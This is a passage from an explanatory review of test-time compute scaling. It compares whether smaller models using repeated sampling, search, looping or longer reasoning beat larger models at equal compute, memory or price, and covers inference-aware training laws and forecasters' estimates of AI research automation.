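
Hassid and colleagues also tried choosing among answers without tests. They generated 2,000 answers per problem with Code Llama 7B and ranked them by the probability one of the four Code Llama models gave each answer. Larger models ranked better, and even the 7B model improved its results by ranking its own answers. But for equal time, this method never beat a single answer from a larger model that picked the most probable token at each step. Adding a verifier trained to judge programs made no difference, probably because it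 normally relies on the results of running them.

A better scoring model might close the gap, but running it also takes compute. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for the best model size at each inference budget. They tested several sizes of Pythia on GSM8K, and two sizes of Llemma, a mathematics model, on GSM8K and MATH-500. A 34-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and a vote weighted by those scores chose one.

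Small Pythia models were best at low budgets. As the budget grew, their accuracy levelled off and larger models overtook them. Wu and colleagues fitted this relation between the budget C, in operations per question, and the best number of parameters N:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

Under the paper's equation, a tenfold increase in the compute budget therefore calls for a model 6.9 times as large that generates only 1.4 times as many tokens, so most of the extra compute goes to model size. This is surprising because the paper mainly recommends small models.

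The Llemma results look better for the smaller model. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with a tree search they had designed, in which the reward model scores each step of a solution and the system writes more continuations of the steps that score well. The last column of this table adds an estimate of the reward model's own arithmetic, assuming that it reads every answer once:

| Model and method | Answers | MATH-500 accuracy | Published arithmetic (10¹⁴ operations) | With the reward model (10¹⁴ operations) |
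| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llemma 7B, sampling | 256 | 45.5% | 10.0 | 59 |
| Llemma 34B, sampling | 64 | 46.7% | 12.1 | 24 |
| Llemma 7B, tree search | 32 | 46.8% | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Llemma 34B, tree search | 32 | 49.2% | 7.1 | 14 |

The published totals seem to leave out the reward model. Under the 2N rule, the totals for the sampling runs match the compute either model needs to write answers of about 280 tokens, with none left for scoring. Including the reward model reverses the sampling comparison, because the 7B model then uses 2.4 times as much compute as the 34B model and is slightly less accurate. With tree search, the 7B model still matches the 34B model's sampling accuracy with about a third of the compute. The reward model reads a whole answer in one pass, so it takes less time than these compute figures suggest. In the Pythia experiments, though, it was nearly three times as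 large as the largest Pythia model.

The same question applies to *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and that one with 3 billion could do so on the harder AIME problems as well. The small models used scoring models and up to 256 attempts, while the large one answered once.

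If all the answers are the same length, 256 answers from the 1-billion-parameter model take about 63% of the arithmetic of one answer from the 405-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads all 256 would add more than four times the large model's arithmetic, and a 72-billion-parameter scorer would add 45 times. Liu and colleagues tried scorers from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the small model is sometimes a minor part of the system. The experiment shows how far search can raise a small model's accuracy, but it doesn't establish that using the small model takes less computation to reach that accuracy.

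The results depended heavily on the scorer. With some scorers, search did worse than a plain majority vote, because a scorer trained on one model's answers often misjudges another's. The best method also varied with model size. Small models did better when the scorer chose among partial solutions at every step, while the largest did better when the scorer chose among complete answers. Liu and colleagues think small models need the scorer to keep each step on track.

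### The harder the problem, the better the larger model does

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of the effect of difficulty. It compared PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, with a model about 14 times larger on 500 competition mathematics problems. The large model answered each problem once, while the small one, after extra training for the purpose, either searched with a scoring model or revised its own answers. The researchers sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and used the best method at each level.

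Their budget included training. A model 14 times larger also costs 14 times as much to train on the same text, and Snell and colleagues let the small model spend that saving on inference. If M is the ratio of the sizes and R is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on, the small model can multiply its inference by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

| R | Small model's inference allowance, with M = 14 |
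| --- | --- |
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times its normal amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

Only the last row is close to an equal inference budget, which would be 14 times. In that row, the small model still won on easy problems, but the large one generally won on hard ones. With light use, the small model won on the easy and medium levels and sometimes on the fourth level. Extra inference barely helped on the hardest problems.

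People often cite this paper for the claim that a small model can outperform one 14 times larger. The claim holds for problems that the small model already solves some of the time, and it is strongest for a model that few people will use. The comparison doesn't count the 2,048 attempts per problem needed to sort the problems by difficulty, and only the small model had help from a verifier.

Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra computation at inference to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and the difficulty is in reasoning from it. Their results may therefore not carry over to factual questions.

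The switch from small models to large ones also appears outside language. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, to predict the movements of vehicles and pedestrians as sequences of tokens. They drew between 8 and 1,024 possible futures from each of three model sizes, merged similar ones until six remained, and measured how closely the best of the six matched what happened.

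More samples improved every model, but by less and less. Above a certain compute budget, a larger model with fewer samples did better, so each of the three sizes was best over its own range of budgets. The score uses only the best of six predictions, so it is closer to coverage than to the accuracy of a single chosen answer.

In simulated driving, Baniodeh and colleagues sampled 128 plans and chose one for the car to follow. They picked the plan with the smallest average distance to the others, adjusted for how much progress it made along the route. This is a kind of vote that works even when no two plans match exactly, provided there is a sensible way to measure the distance between them. The researchers used 128 samples for every model size, so this part of the study doesn't compare sizes at equal compute.

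### Counting memory as well as arithmetic

Most of these comparisons assume that the resources needed to generate a token are proportional to the model's size. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, point out that this assumption fails for long answers. The server has to read an answer's KV cache to generate each new token, and small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has 53 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes.

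Suppose the H100 chip from earlier runs a batch large enough that the time to read the weights is negligible. The chip time per token is then the time for the arithmetic on the weights plus the time to read the cache. The 32B model takes about 9 times as much chip time per token as the 0.6B model over an answer of 500 tokens, but only 2.4 times as much over an answer of 32,000 tokens. If only the arithmetic counted, the chip time for one answer from the 32B model would be enough for 53 answers from the 0.6B model. With answers of 32,000 tokens, it is enough for two or three.

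Sadhukhan and colleagues built a resource measure on the same principle, using the specifications of Nvidia's newer B200 chip, and applied it to about six sizes of Qwen3 on 2024 AIME problems. They first varied how long each model could reason. When the measure counted only arithmetic, every size was the best choice over some range of budgets. When it also included memory, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at budgets where accuracy was below 40%, and the 0.6B model was best only where accuracy was negligible.

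The result was similar when the number of attempts varied and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. When only arithmetic was counted, many attempts by a small model reached high accuracy with the fewest resources, but when memory was included, fewer attempts by the 14B model required less. Below about 14 billion parameters, it was better to use extra resources for a larger model, and above that for more attempts. Choosing the model by the measure that includes memory reduced the resources needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

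The threshold of 14 billion parameters fell to 7 billion for a family of Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It also depends on the attention design, and Sadhukhan and colleagues propose changing that design so that the model reads only the most relevant parts of the cache. This raised accuracy on AIME by up to 60 points at low budgets, because the same budget then covered many more tokens. They calculated resource use from the chip's specifications, so the threshold could be different on a real server.

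*Kinetics* is one of several 2025 studies that object to counting only arithmetic operations. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues more generally that methods for using more inference mostly optimize the use of compute rather than the performance of the whole system.

### Several attempts or one longer one

A model can also use a larger budget to think for longer in a single attempt. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling, and calls independent attempts parallel scaling. In the paper's theory, the better choice depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability.

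Snell and colleagues found that the best way to divide a budget between revisions and independent attempts depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best. On harder problems, a mixture of revisions and fresh starts was often better. They reason that a first attempt at an easy problem is usually on the right track and needs only correction, while a hard problem may require a different approach. Choosing the mixture according to difficulty matched the accuracy of picking the best of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

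Some tasks leave little choice about how to use the budget, because each step depends on the one before. In Sinha and colleagues' addition test, for example, written reasoning helped far more than voting.

The same number of tokens can take different amounts of chip time, however, because the total amount of cache reading grows with the square of an answer's length. One answer of 30,000 tokens requires ten times as much cache reading as ten answers of 3,000. On the assumptions used above, the single long answer would take Qwen3-32B nearly seven times as much chip time. The user would also wait about ten times as long, since the server can write the ten short answers at once.

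Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared longer reasoning with majority voting on the MATH-500 problems. They used s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and either let it reason for between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens or took a majority vote over several answers of fixed length. Longer reasoning was more accurate for the same number of tokens, but voting was better for the same waiting time, and reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times as fast. A user in a hurry should therefore prefer several shorter attempts, provided each is long enough to solve the problem and the answers can be put to a vote.

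A model's size also affects how much it gains from longer reasoning. In experiments by Sadhukhan and colleagues, only the 14B and 32B models used more than 10,000 tokens effectively once memory was taken into account.

### Running the same layers twice

A small model can do more arithmetic per token without writing more text, by passing each token through some of its layers a second time. This is called looping, and it adds no parameters, so the model takes up no more disk space. If a model has N layers and repeats m of them, each token takes (N + m)/N times as much arithmetic. For example, repeating 6 of 24 layers adds 25% to the arithmetic per token.

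Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested whether that extra 25% is worthwhile. They added loops to Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters during a short period of further training. They also trained a twin of each model on the same data without the loop. They compared each looped model's result with the best its twin could get using the same amount of arithmetic or less, trying answer-length limits from half to twice the usual one.

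They also repeated the test with budget forcing, a rule that stops the reasoning shortly before the token limit so that the model always gives an answer. The figures are averages over GSM8K and MATH-500:

| Model | Best twin | Looped | Best twin, with budget forcing | Looped, with budget forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8B | 45.1% | 48.0% | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| 4B | 83.4% | 82.5% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
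| 9B | 86.4% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

Looping helped only the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The differences at 4 and 9 billion parameters are within the margin of error. Budget forcing, which requires no extra compute per token, helped the 0.8B model about three times as much as looping did. Many of that model's failures were unfinished answers, because its reasoning repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

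The larger models still had room to improve. After longer training, the 9B model scored 7.9 points higher than the 4B model on five benchmarks including AIME. Sukthanker and Cameron estimated that if extra arithmetic were as useful as extra size, a loop that used 29% more arithmetic per token should have raised the 4B model's score by about 2.5 points. The loop produced no gain, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. They don't know why the smallest model benefits from the loop when the 4B model doesn't.

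A small experiment that trained models from scratch suggests that adding new parameters works better than reusing existing ones with the same compute. A looped model with 113 million parameters reached a loss of 3.289 nats, while a model that had extra layers instead of a loop, and took the same compute to train and run, reached 3.268. Looped models trained on trillions of tokens have done better, and some compete with ordinary models several times their size.

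If memory allows, a larger model is a better choice than a looped smaller one. Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on MATH-500 and took about 1.3 times as long as a looped Qwen3-8B, which scored 76.6%. The gap was far wider between smaller models. After the same short training, the ordinary 4B model scored 83% and the looped 0.8B model 48%. The 4B model was only 1.4 times slower per token, but it needed about five times the memory. Looping therefore mainly suits devices such as phones, where memory is the tightest limit.

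### Equal money, and the case of agents

Brown and colleagues also compared models by price, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that a model has to fix by editing a program. All three models worked within the same software framework:

| Model | Attempts | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | 3.6 cents |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | 13 cents |
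| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | 17 cents |

DeepSeek's model, the cheapest of the three, solved more issues with five attempts than either of the others did with one, for less than a third of the price, when the program's own tests were used to choose among the five. Further gains were expensive. The model solved 56% of the issues with 250 attempts at each, which at the same price per attempt would cost $1.80 per issue, ten times the cost of one attempt by Claude. The sizes of the two closed models are unknown, so the comparison is of price rather than parameter count.

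Du and colleagues tested reasoning models from 2026. The largest Qwen3.5 model got 67.5% of their problems right, and the 9B model got 21.5%. Based on the costs they reported, one attempt by the largest model costs as much as 3.5 attempts by the 9B model.

Even with a perfect checker, the small model would solve at most 57% of the problems with an average of 3.5 attempts spread evenly over them. It could save money by stopping at its first success on each problem and spend the savings on the unsolved ones. This would raise its score to about 75% if all the problems were equally hard for it, but it solved half of the science problems and few of the mathematical ones. The large model is therefore probably the better buy for this mixture, though the small model is the better buy for the science problems alone.

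With agents, it also matters what each extra attempt consists of. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) tested a single model, DeepSeek V3.2, with its reasoning mode turned off. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The model solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles with one attempt at each.

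Moghe and Chin then split the work between copies of the model. Five copies looked for patterns, and another read their notes and wrote programs, which the system tested on the example grids. With two final answers allowed per puzzle, the system solved 57.5% of the puzzles at 25 cents a puzzle. Writing more programs from the same notes soon stopped helping, because testing on the examples already identified nearly all the correct programs among the candidates. Adding more copies to look for patterns helped more. When the system could also look for new patterns after a program failed, it solved 67.25% at 62 cents a puzzle.

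This experiment is relevant to designing a fair test, although it doesn't compare model sizes. For the same money, ten attempts by a small model might beat a large model if they explore different ideas, but may lose if they repeat the same approach.

### Which side won

| Test | Held equal | More computation with a smaller model won | A larger model won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassid and colleagues | Arithmetic or server time | Programming, when tests chose the answer | Programming without tests; the 7B model also fell behind on harder problems at larger budgets |
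| Brown and colleagues | Arithmetic | Formal proofs, and mathematics with a perfect checker | Competitive programming |
| Brown and colleagues | Price (the winner cost less) | Software faults, with tests | – |
| Snell and colleagues | Arithmetic for training and inference together | Easy problems; also medium ones if the model sees little use | Hard problems, especially if the model sees heavy use |
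| Wu and colleagues | Arithmetic, apparently without the scorer | Low budgets | Budgets beyond the point where the small model's accuracy levels off |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Arithmetic | Low budgets | High budgets |
| Sadhukhan and colleagues | Arithmetic and memory traffic | Qwen3 models that already had 14 billion parameters or more | Qwen3 models below 14 billion parameters |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Nothing exactly; the larger model took 1.3 times as long | – | Competition mathematics, against a looped 8B model |

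## Choosing the size before training when the model will be sampled

The tests in the previous section compared finished models. A developer who knows how people will use a model can choose its size and amount of training text to suit that use before training it. Compute-optimal training leaves out the compute needed to process tokens after training.

### When each question gets one answer

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost to Hoffmann's formula. They fix the loss that the developer wants and look for the model that reaches it with the least total compute, which means minimising

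6ND + 2NU

where D is the number of training tokens and U is the number of tokens the model will read and write over its lifetime.

By Besiroglu's constants, a model half the compute-optimal size needs 1.26 times the training compute. The extra training takes 0.26 × 6ND, and the smaller model saves half of 2NU in use, so halving the size reduces total compute once U is more than about 1.6 times D. Going from half the optimal size to a quarter reduces it further only when U is more than about 39 times D. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, those thresholds are 2.2 trillion and 54 trillion tokens of use.

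Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann's published constants and solved the problem numerically:

| Compute-optimal model to match | Tokens in use | Best size | Total compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | 100 billion | 6 billion, on 1.18 times the text | not given |
| 13 billion | 2 trillion | 7 billion | 17% |
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 13.6 billion, on 2.84 times the text | 28% |

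The savings can be larger in money than in arithmetic, because chips are idle much of the time while generating text. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training uses 50% of a chip's capacity and generation only 1%. Under those assumptions, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that handles 2 trillion tokens needs 1.3% more arithmetic than the most efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. A busy server with large batches uses much more than 1% of a chip's capacity, so the cost difference would usually be smaller.

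To test whether small models keep learning from very large amounts of text, Sardana et al. trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest were trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on up to 1,000. The loss kept falling, so they saw no evidence for a critical size below which a model can never match a larger one. But in Hoffmann's formula, a model below the critical size also keeps improving without ever catching up, so the experiment doesn't rule out a critical size.

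They also found that extra text helps less than the usual fits predict. The formula overestimated the benefit of much longer training when they fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. Including all the runs raised the estimated floor, E, from 0.17 to 1.45 nats, which again shows that such fits determine it poorly. A developer who relied on an ordinary scaling law would probably choose a model a little too small.

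In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that models of the same size can differ in latency by a factor of up to 3.5, depending on their architecture, so they added architecture to the law. They object to Sardana's version because a developer has to guess U before training, which is hard for a product that doesn't exist yet.

### Exchange rates between training and use

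Sardana's law gives no credit for generating more tokens per question. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated how much a developer could save on training by doing more work per answer, and the reverse. They studied overtraining, repeated sampling, tree search in a board game, and pruning, which removes the least important weights. The first two columns of this table give their overall estimates, and the last follows from them:

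| Kind of task | Change in inference and training compute, at equal performance | When the change lowers total compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts | 10 to 100 times the inference, about a tenth of the training | Lifetime inference would have cost less than 1% to 10% of training |
| Tasks with steps of reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times the inference, about a hundredth of the training | Less than 0.1% to 1% |
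| Tasks whose solutions are cheap to check | 100,000 to a million times the inference, a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the training | Less than 0.0001% to 0.001% |
| Most tasks, in the other direction | A tenth of the inference, 10 to 100 times the training | More than 10 to 110 times as much as training |

GPT-3's training took about as much compute as generating a trillion tokens. The first exchange, less training compute for more inference compute, would therefore have reduced total compute only if GPT-3 had generated fewer than 10 to 100 billion tokens in total. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that 300 million people each making one 1,000-token query a day would need 110 trillion tokens a year. Using less training compute makes sense for a model that will do a few very valuable jobs. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell models that need little compute to run, and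 to use the same models with far more compute per answer for themselves or a few customers.

The rate for checkable tasks is the least certain. It comes mostly from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for competitive programming. The researchers who estimated it extended their curve over twice the range of the data and said they had low confidence in the result. On an easier mathematics test, extra samples stopped helping. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs, the exchange shrank to about 28 times the inference compute for a tenth of the training compute.

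The last row may overstate what overtraining alone can achieve. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from Hoffmann's formula that overtraining can cut inference compute by a factor of about 5 if training compute increases about 16 times. Besiroglu's constants put the increase at 14 times, but they also imply that a model a tenth of the compute-optimal size can't match the larger model's performance, however much text it is trained on.

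### What reasoning models have shown about these rates

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, provided a test of the first two rows. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much more pre-training an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart on tests of mathematics and science. The central estimate was ten times as much, with a range of 1 to 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. The reasoning model therefore needed about a tenth of the training but roughly 20 to 60 times the inference. This trade-off is within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson had given for most language tasks.

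But the models had also received extra training in how to reason, so the longer answers account for only part of the gain. Epoch AI divided the gain about equally between the training and the longer answers. Claude 3.7 wrote more than its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off, and Toby Ord of the University of Oxford counted that difference as inference too. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) attributes to longer answers 28 of the 34 points gained on hard mathematics problems, 15 of 24 on GPQA Diamond and 45 of 49 on a mock AIME. Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 started from Claude 3.5, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

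For some tasks, more inference compute is not a useful substitute for training compute. On about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, with little improvement at guessing where a photograph was taken or at creative writing. This roughly fits the 2023 restriction to tasks that don't depend on particular facts.

Training a model to reason trades off against inference at its own rate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's results that 100 times as much inference gives the same gain as 10,000 times as much reasoning training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*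 points out that rising token counts can also mislead, because models now take on larger tasks.

Long reasoning increases the number of tokens a model generates when it is used. Under Sardana's law, that favours a smaller model with more training, provided it can reach the same loss as a larger one and doesn't write much longer answers.

### Train-to-Test laws

Until 2026, nobody had chosen the model size, the amount of text and the number of attempts together. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, did so with what they call Train-to-Test laws. (Nicholas Roberts also led the comparison of knowledge and code described earlier.) They set two budgets, one for training and one for the compute spent on each token of output, added up over k parallel attempts:

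6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

Their first law predicts a loss for k attempts. The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of pass@k. Averaged over a task, they model it as

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The first three terms have the same form as in Hoffmann's law, with constants fitted to the task. The fourth is the loss that more attempts could remove. With the inference budget fixed, k is C_inf/2N, so the fourth term becomes G(2N/C_inf)^γ, which grows with model size. The best model then satisfies

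αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the condition for compute-optimal training. The last term makes the size penalty on the left larger at the optimum, so the best model is smaller and trains on more text.

Since the two budgets are separate, a developer needs to know how much to spend per question but not how many questions people will ask, which Sardana's law requires them to guess. The separation also means that the laws can't show whether to move money from training to use.

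The first law has an odd consequence. Because the terms simply add, going from one attempt to 100 lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, good or bad. The second law avoids this by predicting accuracy, using the Beta distribution from the discussion of repeated sampling. It works in three steps:

1. Predict the loss for a single attempt from N and D.
2. Turn that loss into an average success rate, μ, with an S-shaped curve, and into a second number, ν, that measures how little the questions differ in difficulty.
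3. Set a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν. The share of questions still unsolved after k attempts is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to k − 1.

The earlier example in which ten attempts solved 50% of the problems has μ = 0.2 and ν = 1.25.

### Twenty-seven attempts against two

Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters, trained on between 50 million and 120 billion tokens. Most came from an earlier study, and the group trained 21 more, all overtrained, to fill the region the laws indicated. Four of the eight tasks were existing tests, including LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage. The others were sets of 1,000 short questions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

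Both laws led to much smaller models and much more text than compute-optimal training does, especially the second law. When the group fitted the laws without the overtrained models and used them to predict those models' performance, the average error was 2.8% for the first law and 8.4% for the second. Both laws somewhat overestimated how well these models would perform, which agrees with Sardana's finding that ordinary fits overestimate the value of extra text.

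The most direct evidence is a comparison of actual models with equal budgets. Each had 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations of training, and each could use 2 × 10⁹ operations per output token. The numbers of attempts below follow from that budget, and some are fractions because the researchers calculated pass@k from a formula:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Attempts | pass@k | Best model by compute-optimal training | Attempts | pass@k |
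| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMBADA | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| Arithmetic in steps | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1.1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M | 12 | 14.6% | 901M | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Everyday cause and effect | 37M | 27 | 8.1% | 901M | 1.1 | 1.4% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37M | 27 | 6.0% | 901M | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 37M | 27 | 1.4% | 901M | 1.1 | 0.3% |
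| SciQ (science) | 37M | 27 | 1.2% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149M | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.07% |

The overtrained model did better on every task. On LAMBADA, it solved nearly twice as many questions as the 455-million-parameter model, at a twelfth of the size. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, compared with about 20 per parameter for the larger one. The best overtrained model for simple knowledge was more than twice as large as the best one for arithmetic. This agrees with the earlier evidence that facts need more parameters, though the group tested only a few sizes.

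The result also held after the group fine-tuned the models on three of the tasks. When the group counted only errors in the answers during fine-tuning, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters reached 66.8% on SciQ, against 57.6% for the best compute-optimal model, with 347 million. The overtrained model's lead on SciQ was proportionally much smaller than before fine-tuning. On ARC-Easy the scores were 8.2% and 3.4%. The best amount of overtraining fell slightly after fine-tuning. Roberts and colleagues also cite other work that found overtrained models harder to fine-tune.

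### How far the result carries

The scores below 2% are weak evidence. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 25%, but here the models saw no options and had to produce the exact wording of the reference answer. The SciQ score rose from 1.2% to over 50% with fine-tuning, so the required form of the answer probably caused much of the original difficulty. LAMBADA and the arithmetic questions are better evidence.

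The group measured the probability that each model assigned to the reference answer and used it to calculate what repeated sampling would achieve, rather than having the models answer the questions 27 times. This is a valid way to estimate pass@k for answers with a fixed wording, but pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, and someone asking for the capital of Egypt doesn't have one.

The budget of 2Nk also leaves out attention and memory traffic. Including them makes little difference for one-word answers, but with long reasoning it can cut the number of attempts a small model is allowed from dozens to two or three, as the earlier calculation for Qwen3 showed.

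The forecasts also extend to a training budget of 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times the largest in the experiments. At 3,100 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would need 22 trillion tokens of text and a 70-billion-parameter model would need 220 trillion. The first figure is not far beyond current practice, since Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, but the second would probably require a lot of repeated or synthetic text. Roberts and colleagues plan to test larger models and more realistic inference costs.

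For now, their results support training a smaller model for longer when the answers are short and a program can check them, but only weakly support shrinking a general assistant.

### Training also makes samples more useful

The first Train-to-Test law assumes that attempts are worth as much to a poorly trained model as to a well-trained one. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly, in which this is false. A linear predictor learns from noisy examples. Some inputs have much noisier answers than others, and this noise is their built-in difficulty. An attempt succeeds if a fresh draw of the answer lands close to the prediction. (With a language model, the attempts vary and the right answer stays fixed, but Levi shows that this changes only the constants.)

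An input can be hard for two reasons. Its answers may be so scattered that few land near any prediction, or they may be tightly grouped while the predictor is wrong about where. More training examples fix only the second problem. For large k, the share of inputs still unsolved after k attempts is therefore a sum of two power laws:

c₁k^−s + c₂k^−r

Training raises the exponent r by reducing the predictor's error, but it doesn't change s, which comes from the built-in difficulty. When k is large, the smaller exponent determines how fast the unsolved share falls with more attempts, so training speeds up that fall until r reaches s. If training raises the smaller exponent from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, halving the unsolved share takes 4 times as many attempts instead of 16.

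Levi derives from this the rule that extra compute should go into training while the exponent is still rising, and into more attempts once it has levelled off. Two small experiments showed the same pattern. One trained a linear classifier on images that people had labelled inconsistently. The other fine-tuned a small language model on a larger model's solutions to GSM8K problems, and the exponent rose and then levelled off as the number of solutions grew from 10 to 6,309.

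This is a second reason to overtrain a model that will make many attempts. Extra text improves the first answer and, in Levi's theory, makes each later attempt more useful. But Levi varied the number of training examples, not parameters, and notes that the level at which the exponent stops rising may depend on the architecture. If that level is lower for a small model because it has no room for some of the facts or skills a task needs, longer training can't make up the difference. Nobody has measured how that level changes with model size.

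## Forecasters' estimates of trading quality for speed and copies

Forecasters want to know how fast AI research would go if AI systems did most of it. A company with such systems could use a technical advance to make them think better, think faster or run in more copies, so forecasters have to estimate how much a gain in one is worth in terms of the others. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains that timelines depend on how much AI contributes to its own development, which in turn depends on how intelligence relates to productivity. Nobody has measured this relation for systems that don't exist yet, so the forecasters' figures are judgements, even where they start from measurements.

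### What a tenfold gain might buy

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave explicit rates for this tradeoff in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), which he called more speculative than his usual posts. Effective compute is a measure that counts better methods as if they were more hardware. If a new training method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute, effective compute has risen tenfold.

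For each tenfold gain, Greenblatt estimates that a company could have three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. The standard deviations refer to the spread of ability among people in one profession. In a profession of 2 million people, they correspond roughly to these ranks:

| Standard deviations above the median | Rank |
| --- | --- |
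| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 5 | Just above the best person |

His median guess is that a company would gain a factor of a million in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automated its research. Applying the rates six times gives:

| | At full automation | After a millionfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel instances | 20,000 | 20 million |
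| Speed, relative to a human researcher | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in AI research | Slightly below the best human | About 6 standard deviations above the best human |

Greenblatt attributes only a factor of five in the initial speed to thinking faster. He multiplies that by three for working at all hours, two for better coordination, and two for adjusting the compute spent on each step or handing some work to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50.

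### Where the 1.2 comes from

Greenblatt compared several cases in which ability rose with compute or brain size:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | About 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

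The first comparison, between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, is the most relevant to model size. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT law school test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt infers from prices and estimates of training compute that GPT-3.5 was probably about a tenth of GPT-4's size and trained for about as long. If so, a model a tenth the size scored about one standard deviation lower, which is the distance from the 84th percentile to the median. OpenAI has not published either model's size, and GPT-4 may also have had better methods.

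The higher figures are harder to defend. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero improved from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to slightly above the best. Greenblatt warns that comparing two points in the same run can make progress look faster than it is, partly because of the learning-rate schedule, which also misled Kaplan's group.

For the brain, Greenblatt starts from the finding that people with 12% more brain volume, one standard deviation, have IQs about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 such steps, which would add 6 standard deviations of IQ. But the correlation comes from people within a few standard deviations of the average brain volume, and brain size may partly reflect age or genes that affect IQ in other ways. Greenblatt gives this comparison little weight, although it raises his estimate above 1.

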